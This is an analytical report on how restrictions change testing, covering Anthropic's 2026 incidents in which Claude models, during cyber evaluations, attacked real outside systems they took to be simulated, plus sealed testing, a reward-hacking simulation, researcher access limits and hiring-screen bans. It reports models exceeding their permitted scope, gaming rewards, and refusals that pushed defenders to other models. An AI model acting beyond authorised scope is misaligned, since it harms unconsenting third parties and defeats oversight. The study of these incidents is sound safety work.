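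The prompt must state which targets and actions are in scope, and it must phrase the limits as instructions. Anthropic's example is "You should not access the internet" in place of "You do not have internet access." An instruction still applies if the sandbox fails to block access. In the July cases, the prompts falsely told the models they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat any real system they found as part of the simulation.

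Finally, a monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. As a result, it did not discover the January incident until August.

Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, including the ones that went wrong, were already supposed to run without internet access, so for most tests the new rules enforce the old design. Only tests designed to use the internet lose something when they are sealed.

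Some of the conditions should make the results more reliable. Checking that tasks are solvable prevents impossible tasks from being counted as model failures. Clear instructions make bad behaviour easier to interpret, since a model that leaves the scope has disobeyed an instruction rather than misread a vague one.

But the same conditions also hide some behavior. Ordinary users often forget to set limits, and a test that always sets them will not show what a model does without them. Live monitoring also limits what testers can learn. In July, Anthropic could compare how three models behaved once they had signs that their targets were real, because nobody had stopped the runs. Under the new rules, a monitor should end such a run at the first step outside the scope, so the tester learns that the model left the scope but not whether it would have stopped on its own.

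### When tests may still use the internet

Anthropic accepts that some evaluations may need internet access, as an exception to the default. For pre-release models, it works with the outside tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs in which the model acts outside its declared scope. This resembles a small authorised-tester regime, except that the developer of the model being tested grants the permission. Anthropic has not published a numerical standard for "reliably", so an outside tester cannot know in advance what will be enough.

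In October Anthropic widened its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It also discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases in which Claude took actions it should not have on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and says they had minimal real-world impact.

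This is the clearest evidence so far of a substitution effect in AI cyber testing, although it extends beyond cyber evaluations. Anthropic abandoned some tests and replaced others with offline versions. The Tribune does not say how many tests fell into each group or what they measured. There is no date for lifting the restriction. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in its trials, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so this is weak evidence that the tools would stop new ones.

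The UK's AI Security Institute has used both live and simulated tests. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5, running without its cyber safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, unlike in the misconfigured tests. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* says that, according to the institute, the model did not escape its sandbox and no real-world harm resulted. In September the institute reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested entirely in simulation.

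Two tests are not enough to show a move from live to simulated testing. They covered different developers' models, and an evaluator may prefer a simulation for one question and live access for another. This would be a documented substitution only if the institute said that the first test led it to simulate the second.

### What a sealed test can miss

Advocates of realistic tests object that sealed tests may not show how a model behaves in the real world. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* argues that a meaningful cyber test needs realistic systems and targets, and enough freedom for the model to behave unexpectedly. A simulated network may contain only the problems its designers thought of. The model may also act differently if it takes the setting to be artificial.

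The second problem can bias a result in either direction. Suppose a model attacks systems outside its permitted scope in a share $q$ of runs when it treats the setting as artificial, and in a share $p$ when it treats it as real. If it treats the setting as artificial in a share $b$ of all runs, the overall rate is

$$b\,q + (1-b)\,p.$$

The table uses invented numbers. In both rows, the model treats 90% of sealed tests as artificial, but only 10% of real situations.

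| Model's habit | $q$ | $p$ | Rate in sealed tests | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves better when it suspects a test | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 27.2% |
| Behaves worse because nothing seems real | 30% | 2% | 27.2% | 4.8% |

The test makes a dangerous model look fairly safe in the first row and exaggerates the danger in the second. Someone who sees only the result cannot tell the kind or size of the error.

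The 2026 incidents provide some evidence of the second habit. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that the action it was considering would be wrong on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed the year 2026, and went ahead. Opus 4.7 recognised that a system was real and continued anyway. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing much from this comparison, since the three models faced different tasks and nobody had designed the runs as an experiment.

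The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media reports that the model considered the possibility that its target belonged to an unrelated third party in only 1% of its blocks of reasoning, all around one point in the run. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, 79% of its answers described the target as built for the exercise and 21% described it as a real machine that was still part of the exercise, while none described it as probably belonging to an outsider.

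These figures describe one model in one incident, so they do not measure how often models in general confuse tests and reality. The model's answers to later questions also may not reliably show what drove its earlier actions. The figures do show how completely a model can mistake the real world for a test, though the prompt had encouraged that mistake.

This complicates the case for live testing. A tester might connect a model to the internet to see how it behaves in the real world, but a model that expects realistic simulations may mistake the real world for a simulation. Designers of sealed tests add realistic details, so those details don't prove that a target is real. In the formula, live access changes the setting but may leave $b$ high.

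Evidence from training also suggests that models sometimes act for an imagined examiner. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that did not mention a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove the habit. This shows a habit from one setting carrying over into another, but it does not show that the model behaved more safely when it expected an audience.

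The objection is weaker when testers are measuring capability. If a model tries as hard in a simulation as it would in the real world, a success shows that it has the skill, whether or not it treats the setting as real. A failure is harder to interpret, because the simulation may lack something the model would have used in the real world. Whether the model treats the setting as real matters much more when testers want to know if it will respect limits.

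### Learning more from simulations

Simulations can still distinguish a badly behaved model from a better one. Anthropic showed this with an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn its training reward without doing the task. It trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. It then placed the model in scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. Another language model simulated the result of every action, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real system.

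The deliberately corrupted model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outsiders. The same model before this extra training misbehaved less, as did several public models. The simulation therefore detected a difference that the researchers had created on purpose, which is a useful check, but a difference this large should be easier to find than a rare fault in an ordinary model. Anthropic's August post does not name the public models, so readers cannot tell from it whether the simulation would have given warning of the behaviour that Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had already shown.

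Another approach is to replay a real incident with changes. Anthropic says it is resampling its models while altering particular features of the environment. A researcher could, for example, remove the false statement about internet access, let the model continue from the same point many times, and count how often it stops. Anthropic is also inspecting the models' internal states for signs of what setting they thought they were in. If these methods work, testers could learn about a model's judgement from a past incident without risking another.

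### The case against using outsiders as test subjects

Even if live tests are more informative, the organisations they harm have not agreed to take part. The Next Web accepts that developers normally run and supervise their own safety research, but finds this harder to defend once the testing has affected companies that were never meant to be involved. Drug trials can also harm people, but the volunteers know they are in a trial. The organisations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed the intrusions, as far as Anthropic could establish from the two it had reached.

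The law may not excuse such harm either. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that once a victim files a complaint, prosecutors must investigate and, if an offence is plausible, bring charges. This overstates the duty in countries such as the United States, where prosecutors may decline a case, but a tester would be unwise to count on that.

This argument is stronger against careless live testing than against all live testing. A tester could connect a model to the internet but let it attack only machines whose owners have agreed, with a monitor that blocks everything else. Anthropic's case-by-case exception could allow this. But the monitor has to work on a model whose abilities the tester does not yet know, because the test is meant to measure them. Rare failures also matter more when testers run the same evaluation many thousands of times.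 At the July rate of one harmful run in about 23,500, a programme of 100,000 runs would produce about four harmful runs.

### What testers lost, and who can check

The summer pause delayed tests, which does little damage if the developer also delays the release. If the model is released first, the chance to test it before release is permanently lost. Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July, one day after the halt, so the pause had almost no time to affect its pre-release testing. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, so it is more likely to have missed outside tests, but Anthropic did not say in its August post whether it did.

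External tests are harder to replace than internal ones. Anthropic says its partners provide an independent assessment and more varied environments than it could build alone. If its own staff had run the tests instead while partners waited, the results would have lacked both advantages. There is no published count of the evaluations Anthropic cancelled, postponed or took over.

The effect of the restriction is also difficult to separate from that of the incidents. A company that had just discovered such failures would probably have tightened its sandboxes even if it had never paused a test. The dates and Anthropic's statements show that it changed its practice in response to events, but they do not show what the pause contributed.

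The record therefore indicates that testing paused briefly and resumed with a stricter method, and that a wider restriction since October has ended some tests and moved others offline. It does not yet show a lasting switch to cruder tests. To show that, someone would have to run the old tests, including those Anthropic dropped, and the new ones on the same model and compare what they find.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced access for six METR employees, with tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, with limited redactions for matters such as customer data.

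Those terms are much better than the ones for METR's review of 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's publication review. But they describe their work as relatively lightweight, and the review is not the promised investigation of the incidents.

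In its security update of 31 August, METR (2026) also said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of models hacking third parties, and promised more detail. Anthropic's first scan missed an incident, so the fuller check matters. METR and other invited partners have a developer's permission to test, while independent researchers may risk losing their accounts for similar work.

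## Access limits on independent researchers

METR tests unreleased models at their developers' invitation. Academics, journalists, artists and security specialists who test AI models without an invitation usually work through an ordinary customer account. Many leading models are closed, meaning they run only on servers the company controls, so the company can stop a legal test by closing the researcher's account.

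### What company terms forbade in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how developers' policies restrict independent researchers, based on a comparison of seven developers. A company's usage policy lists what customers may not ask of a model, and its terms of service allow it to close a customer's account or sue over a violation. Usage policies typically prohibit jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and requests for material such as hate speech or misinformation. A researcher testing whether a model will produce hate speech has to ask for some, which breaks the terms regardless of motive.

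Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at four of the seven companies. Few of the seven explained their decisions or heard appeals:

| Company | Known suspension of a researcher | Gave users some justification | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
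| Meta | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

The team withheld most details of the suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check how many suspensions there were or what prompted them. Many researchers hesitated to red-team OpenAI's models, even though the company was often lax in enforcing its rules.

Some companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to an account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, which gave little assurance to researchers whose results might embarrass the company.

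The team drew on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues to learn how researchers responded. They describe people who delay studies, choose milder attacks (on text rather than images, for instance) or share findings only with close contacts. The sample leaves out anyone the terms deterred completely, so it probably understates how often researchers abandon studies. But it consists largely of people who wanted the terms changed, and they may have remembered the obstacles better than the tests that went smoothly.

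### Company policies in 2025 and 2026

A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. But OpenAI had read a draft of the 2024 paper and widened its safe harbour to include research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, academic work on model safety. Anthropic had begun to pay outsiders for new universal jailbreaks that could expose dangers in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks if testers disclosed the flaws properly, but it made no explicit legal promise. In general, company policies still barred researchers from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to American national security.

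In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-bounty programmes for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that voluntarily adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers and to support them if a third party brings a claim. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI selects its own network of red-teamers and commissions their work, which for some members amounts to as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows only the minimum steps needed to prove that a vulnerability exists and bars researchers from disclosing it to anyone else until the company gives them notice.

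Model terms may be getting stricter. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports that they typically tighten over time, and gives the example of AI in job and police interviews. Organisations have begun to try AI for these uses, but some models' terms prevent academics from testing it for them. The study proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

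The appeals process has become easier to find. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. In the preceding six months, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3%. These figures cover all users, so they show that the company corrects some mistakes but not how often it suspends researchers.

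### Testing open-weight models instead

A researcher who fears suspension can download an open-weight model and test it on a private computer, with no account to suspend. Longpre and colleagues found that most independent red-teaming concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which was popular partly for this reason. Open weights also let researchers inspect the model's internal computations, compare it with the version that preceded safety training, and rely on it not to change during a study. Some researchers would therefore have chosen Llama 2 regardless of the access terms for closed models, but nobody has measured how many.

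Testing an open model such as Llama is a cruder way to learn about a closed model than testing the closed model itself. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation*, which rejected a legal exemption for AI testers, describes three kinds of safeguard on a commercial service. Filters inspect prompts and answers, hidden instructions steer the model, and safety training makes it less likely to comply with harmful requests. A test of a Llama model without filters or hidden instructions covers only the safety training that Meta gave it. A jailbreak that works on Llama may fail against another company's filters, and those filters may have faults that no test on Llama could reveal. Someone still has to try the jailbreak on the closed service to find out whether it works there.

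Open-weight models also matter to people who use AI to test or defend other software. The best-documented switch in this group is Hugging Face's move from Claude to a Z.ai model in July 2026. Fortune (2026) identifies the Claude models that refused much of the work as Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the blocked requests contained large volumes of real attack commands, and that the company ran the replacement, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, on its own machines.

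One advantage of the substitute was that the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company. According to SC Media, Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable local model vetted and ready before an incident. Defenders who follow this advice will skip the commercial models from the start, so an emergency switch could become permanent.

The evidence is weaker for people who test software before anyone attacks it. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA*, a French report from July 2026, quotes several security researchers. Chris Thompson, head of RemoteThreat, says that inconsistent refusals push serious researchers towards models such as GLM. Paolo Stagno of CrowdFense also prefers local models for finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, but his main reason would apply even if closed models never refused. He wants to keep details of unpatched flaws from leaking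 into the cloud or a future training set.

Hacktron, a company that sells AI security testing, has prepared for a switch from closed to open-weight models. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain that they compare the two because a closed model may fall under export controls or quietly stop doing security work. They found that the open models still narrowly trailed the best closed ones.

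The size of the gap depends on the task. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* describes a test by the security company Semgrep of how well models find one common flaw, in which an application fails to check whether a user may see the object requested. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that balances missed flaws against false alarms, while the best Claude model tested scored 37%. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said that no open-weight model came close to Anthropic's Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group told Begeek that exploiting a bug can be a key step in confirming that it is real. So in mid-2026, a tester who moved to an open-weight model could find some suspected flaws about as well as before but had a poorer tool for confirming them.

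### New accounts, early publication and silence

In one well-documented case, a banned researcher continued his work under new accounts. The artist Reid Southen, working with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, showed that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce copyrighted film images. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, Midjourney banned Southen twice after he first reported his results, so he created two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those as well and kept the subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that users who try to infringe intellectual property may face legal action or a permanent ban.

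Southen used the same method on the same system after changing accounts, so his findings were no cruder. This is relocation, in which the work moves out of the company's sight. The harm comes from the concealment and falls on everyone else, because a company that finds a hidden account probing its safeguards cannot easily tell a researcher from an attacker.

At least one published study shows researchers giving up on a large test partly because of access limits. *Masterkey*, a comparison of jailbreak attacks on popular chatbots, left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiment. The paper explains that repeated attempts led to account suspension, which made large trials infeasible, and that Ernie was in any case built mainly for Chinese. It includes a smaller test of Ernie, but readers learned much less about Ernie than about the American chatbots, which the team tested without reporting any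 trouble.

The claim that restrictions lead researchers to publish flaws without warning the company rests only on an argument from incentives. Security researchers normally report a flaw privately and wait, often 90 days, before they publish. A researcher who expects the report to trigger a suspension has a reason to publish first, and attackers could then use the flaw before the company fixes it. Longpre and colleagues' discussions point mostly to the opposite reaction, in which cautious researchers publish late or tell only a few people. This avoids publicizing an unpatched flaw but prevents other researchers from checking the work.

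### When social media companies closed their data

Researchers who study social media had already lost access to data in a similar way. In 2018, Facebook sharply limited the data that outside software could collect. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Facebook's owner Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to track how public posts spread.

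According to the headline of a November 2023 Ars Technica article that Longpre and colleagues cite, more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear of a lawsuit. No one has produced a count of any kind for AI testing. But the X count relies on researchers' own accounts of why they stopped, and X also began charging for data that year. Some projects might have ended even without the threat of a lawsuit because researchers could no longer afford the data.

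Researchers who lose official access can scrape web pages, using software to copy what they display, or ask users to donate their own data. Scraping tends to be worse for both privacy and data quality, because it gathers information about people who have not agreed to take part and misses whatever the pages do not display. Donation is better for the donors' privacy because they consent, but volunteers may differ from other users, and their feeds can still contain other people's posts.

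Researchers could lose access even when users had agreed to share their data. Volunteers for New York University's Ad Observatory installed a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in 2021.

Meta later let outside academics study its user data with the University of Michigan as an intermediary. This produced better data than scraping and kept the data under supervision, but it required Meta's cooperation. AI researchers have fewer ways around a refusal. They have little to scrape, because other users' chats with an AI model are not public, while social media posts often are.

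### American law

Two American laws worry AI testers most. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Companies can sue under both laws, and some violations are crimes.

In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the computer-fraud law for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and the department can withdraw the policy because it is not a statute. The definition fits security research better than other kinds of AI research. A serious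 fault, such as a chatbot giving worse advice to women, may not be a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research.

The copyright law looked easier to fix, because the Copyright Office considers exemptions to Section 1201 every three years. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in AI models, and supporters broadened the request to cover research into other harmful outputs. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported on 25 October 2024 that the Office had denied the exemption.

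The Office accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. It refused the exemption because it concluded that Section 1201 was not what stood in the researchers' way. It went through the barriers one at a time:

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why Section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | Open a new account after a ban | Entering valid credentials does not bypass a login system |
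| Limit on the number of requests | Space the requests out | Waiting keeps the user within the limit |
| Safeguards against harmful answers | Write a jailbreak prompt | The service processes it like any other prompt |

An exemption would have changed little, because companies could still have closed accounts for breaking their terms. The Office also feared that exempting these acts would imply that they had been illegal. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy therefore called the reasoning good news for researchers, even though they did not get the exemption. But the Office relied on what it called a thin record, and a court could disagree. Another federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, already disagreed in part, because it thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention.

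The ruling also weakens the evidence that Section 1201 has deterred research. The petitioners named no project that the law had ended, and the record contained many studies of ChatGPT and other closed models with no apparent ill effects. The Office did see some evidence of harm from account suspensions, citing both Southen's bans and the study that left out Ernie. It attributed that harm to the companies' terms and their enforcement, which it had no power to change.

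### Safe harbours by contract, and Europe's data rules

Companies can contractually lift the limits that their own terms place on researchers, and Longpre and colleagues propose two promises for doing so. Under a legal safe harbour, the company agrees not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and it waives the terms that would forbid their work. Under a technical safe harbour, it tries not to suspend their accounts, hears appeals and reinstates anyone it has wrongly penalised. Researchers need both, because protection from lawsuits is little use without an account. A company cannot excuse a crime, so neither promise would help someone who wanted to test an image model for CSAM.

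*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar case, and notes that developers could publish such permissions without waiting for legislation. Klyman and colleagues want governments to impose safe harbours if companies do not adopt them, and cite the European Union's Digital Services Act as a precedent. Article 40 of that law requires very large online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health.

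This goes further than the American policy in one respect, because it obliges companies to provide access. But it was written for platforms that host users' posts, and it covers an AI company only if the company's service counts as a very large platform or search engine. It also gives researchers a right only to data, while red teams need permission to attack a model's safeguards.

### Vetted access for cyber and biology work

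In 2026 the main alternative to open access was a list of approved users. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program give approved security specialists models with looser restrictions, and Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organisations. In June the American government also restricted exports of Mythos and Fable. According to Begeek, Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, while Mythos 5 reopened only to approved American organisations.

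Vetting seems to reduce the pressure to switch without removing it. An anonymous researcher at a smartphone component maker says that without approval, Anthropic's tools become nearly useless once they detect security work. Thompson complains that the limits seem to change almost daily, even inside the programmes. These are individual complaints, and people who are content with a programme have less reason to talk to a reporter.

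The cyber programmes also help people use a model to find faults in other software, whereas Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who want to find and publish faults in the model itself. Those researchers need the company's permission to look, and a company has less reason to give it.

In biology, one route to access is Anthropic's bounty, which rewards people who find jailbreaks that could expose dangers in that field. The bounty suits researchers who can break a safeguard, but it does little for those who want to measure how much a model helps with ordinary laboratory work or how often it refuses harmless questions.

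### Why companies restrict access

Companies can have trouble telling researchers from attackers, because attackers can claim to be researchers and some researchers behave as attackers do. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes biologists who concealed their location and the purpose of their work. One reached Claude from an unsupported region through servers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Anthropic cut them off without establishing whether they meant harm. A good-faith tester using a false name would look much the same, so each such tester makes it harder for the company to identify attackers.

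Publishing a jailbreak in a research paper helps the company repair its model, but other people can use the jailbreak until the repair is made. Testing also costs money. The Copyright Office noted that people who bypass limits on a company's servers impose costs on it, which could affect its ability to offer free or cheap services.

The security researcher Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, replies that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where specialist teams can watch and block them. They can instead take an open-weight model a few months behind the best and strip out its safety training. If so, strict terms mostly burden defenders. Saxe argues this without measuring it, and the great trouble the biologists took to reach Claude suggests that some people still find a closed model worth the risk.

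The disagreement is partly about when to check a tester. A company that approves people beforehand can keep out some impostors, but it also chooses its own critics. Under a safe harbour, testers are judged on their conduct afterwards, which is fairer to outsiders but too late if a tester turns out to be an attacker. Longpre and colleagues suggest a compromise in which universities or non-profits approve researchers, give them traceable access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Companies would no longer pick their own testers, but someone like Southen, an artist with no university affiliation, would first have to find a sponsor.

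## Job applicants: bans on lie detectors, credit checks and criminal-record questions

Researchers have measured some substitution effects in hiring, whereas in the AI cases they have had to infer them from scattered statements and dates. Employers screen applicants to avoid people who will steal, leave early or do the job badly. American governments have banned or delayed the use of lie detectors, credit checks and questions about criminal convictions in this screening. Employers who lost one of these methods still wanted to screen and still had other information about every applicant.

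States and cities adopted laws on credit checks and criminal records in different years, and many exempted certain jobs. Economists can therefore compare covered employers with uncovered ones over the same period, which ECHA could not do for thermal paper. The federal ban on lie detectors took effect nationwide on a single day, so the evidence about it is mostly descriptive.

### From polygraphs to questionnaires

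A polygraph records a person's blood pressure, pulse, breathing and skin resistance while an examiner asks questions. The examiner interprets signs of stress as signs of lying, although honest people can be nervous too. Hanson (1991), in *To Catch a Thief*, cites an estimate of more than 2 million polygraph tests a year in the United States before the ban, three times as many as ten years earlier. Private businesses gave 90% of them, and about three quarters of the tests screened job applicants.

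The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or staff, but it has large exemptions. Federal, state and local governments may test their own employees, and federal agencies may test some contractors in defence and intelligence. According to the Department of Labor, security firms and drug companies may test certain applicants. Other private employers may test an employee whom they reasonably suspect of involvement in a specific loss, such as a theft, but they may not test the whole staff to find out whether anyone is stealing.

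According to Hanson, private employers almost entirely stopped using polygraph tests, and written "integrity tests" replaced them. Some ask directly about past thefts and attitudes to stealing, while others look for personality traits supposedly linked to misconduct. Publishers keep their scoring keys secret, but applicants generally score best if they think that theft is rare and that thieves deserve harsh punishment. A nun in Minnesota failed one of these tests badly, apparently because she was too forgiving.

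By 1990 employers were giving job applicants an estimated 5 million integrity tests a year, more than three times the roughly 1.4 million polygraph tests that private employers had given applicants each year before the ban. Integrity tests were a cheap substitute, at 6 to 15 dollars each compared with 40 to 50 dollars for a polygraph.

The Act did not cause all of that growth, and the lower price of integrity tests would have attracted some employers anyway. The polygraph examiner John Reid developed the first well-known integrity test, the Reid Report, in the late 1940s, and other examiners later built tests for use in states that restricted the polygraph. By the time Congress acted, 22 states and the District of Columbia had already banned lie detectors in private employment. Hanson gives no count of integrity tests from just before the Act, so his figures are not enough to tell how many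 of the 5 million the Act caused.

Members of Congress knew that employers could substitute honesty tests for polygraphs. A House subcommittee had added written and oral honesty tests to the bill's definition of a lie detector, but the full committee removed them so that Congress could consider them separately. The federal regulations, in eCFR's *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1991), therefore exclude honesty tests and handwriting analysis from the ban.

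Two states also tried to ban written honesty tests. Massachusetts prohibits them by name, and Hanson reports that publishers responded with versions that ask about performance and dependability instead of honesty. He warns that these may be even less valid than the originals. If so, banning one substitute for lie detectors led to a worse substitute. Minnesota banned any test "purporting to test" honesty, but in 1981 its Supreme Court found the phrase unconstitutionally vague and limited the ban to tests that measure physiological changes.

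### Whether the written tests were worse

Filling in a questionnaire is less unpleasant for the applicant than taking a lie detector test, though some of the questions are just as intrusive. It is harder to say which method gives the employer more information.

A 1983 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was strongly negative about the polygraph and helped the ban to pass. The office's 1990 report on integrity tests, which Hanson quotes, concluded that the research was insufficient to support the claim that the tests reliably predict dishonest behaviour at work. Test publishers had run or paid for almost all of the studies. Reid had first validated his questionnaire by comparing it with polygraph results, which shows little if the polygraph is unreliable.

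Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, gave different estimates of how well the tests work. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993) estimated a correlation of 0.41 between integrity scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) included only studies that met professional standards for validating tests, and estimated 0.15. The scores therefore account for about 17% of the variation in ratings on the first estimate and 2% on the second (the square of each correlation). In the later analysis, studies by test publishers averaged 0.27 and those by other researchers 0.12, so the commercial interest that worried the Office in 1990 may explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

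The tests are meant to predict misconduct more than general performance, and Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a higher correlation with misconduct, 0.32. That figure depended heavily on employees' own admissions. In studies that used employers' records instead, the correlation was again only about 0.15.

False alarms are a problem here too, as they were in screening image-model add-ons. The American Psychological Association gave Congress an example in which an employer screens 1,000 people, 100 of them dishonest, with a polygraph that is right 85% of the time. The test catches 85 of the dishonest people but also flags 135 honest ones, so 61% of those it flags are honest. The employer still benefits, because only 15 of the 780 people who pass are dishonest, or about 2%, compared with 10% of the original group. Employers may therefore value a test that most rejected applicants would rightly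 call unfair. The same arithmetic applies to a questionnaire.

Neither meta-analysis compares integrity tests with the polygraph, so the evidence does not establish that the substitute was cruder. The case against integrity tests as a substitute rests more on the number of people tested. Whether the switch was an improvement also depends on why one wanted the ban. The legal scholar Terry Dworkin, whom Hanson quotes, argues that Congress cared mainly about employees' privacy and job security, since it exempted the jobs for which it considered screening most critical. For someone with those priorities, replacing an interrogation with a questionnaire is an improvement even if the answers reveal little.

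### Credit checks and the demand for degrees

In a 2012 industry survey, about 47% of American employers used credit checks in hiring. Critics argued that credit reports contain errors, that debts often follow illness or unemployment, and that no research tied a person's credit history to job performance. Washington passed the first state ban in 2007. By November 2019, 11 states had banned the checks for at least some jobs, according to Cortes, Glover and Tasci.

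The most direct evidence of substitution comes from *No More Credit Score*, by Ballance, Clifford and Shoag. They first confirmed that the bans reduced credit checks. In records from Equifax, one of the three large credit bureaus, employers' requests fell by roughly 7% to 11% in states with a ban, relative to other states. This is a surprisingly small drop for a prohibited practice, but the data are noisy, come from one bureau and include exempt industries.

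The researchers then looked at who gained work. Employment data do not include individual credit scores, so they used census tracts, which are small statistical neighbourhoods. They classed a tract as low-score if its average score was below 620, the usual cutoff for subprime borrowers. They compared employment among residents of these tracts with employment among residents of similar tracts in states without a ban, after allowing for each state's general trend. In the main estimates, employment in low-score tracts rose by 3.7% to 7.5%.

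One check on this result looked at commuting across state borders, such as the border between Connecticut, which had a ban, and Massachusetts, which did not. If a ban helps people with poor credit, residents of low-score tracts near the border should become more likely to commute to the state with the ban, compared with their neighbours in higher-score tracts. They did, which makes it harder to attribute the gain to a local boom in poor neighbourhoods. Another check assigned invented start dates to states without bans. Only 6% to 8% of these invented bans produced an estimate as large as that for the real laws, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation.

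Employment fell in tracts with average credit scores between 630 and 650, just above the line, relative to tracts with good scores. Statewide employment did not change detectably, so the bans seem to have moved jobs from one group of workers to another.

Ballance and colleagues analysed about 74 million job advertisements and found that employers in cities with low credit scores asked for more qualifications after a ban on credit checks. Relative to the change in comparable cities without a ban, the share of advertisements requiring a college degree rose by about 5 percentage points, or 22%, and the average experience required rose by three months, or 26%. This suggests that employers replaced credit checks with education and experience as signals of a good worker, which Ballance and colleagues call signal substitution.

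The new signals were worse for Black applicants. Among people in the labour force, the employment rate of Black workers fell by about 1 percentage point relative to other groups after a ban. Ballance and colleagues suggest this may be because a degree requirement would exclude more Black applicants than the credit check did. In their data, neighbourhoods with larger Black populations have fewer college graduates for every resident with a fair credit score. This comparison is between neighbourhoods, so it does not prove that individual employers rejected Black applicants for lack of a degree.

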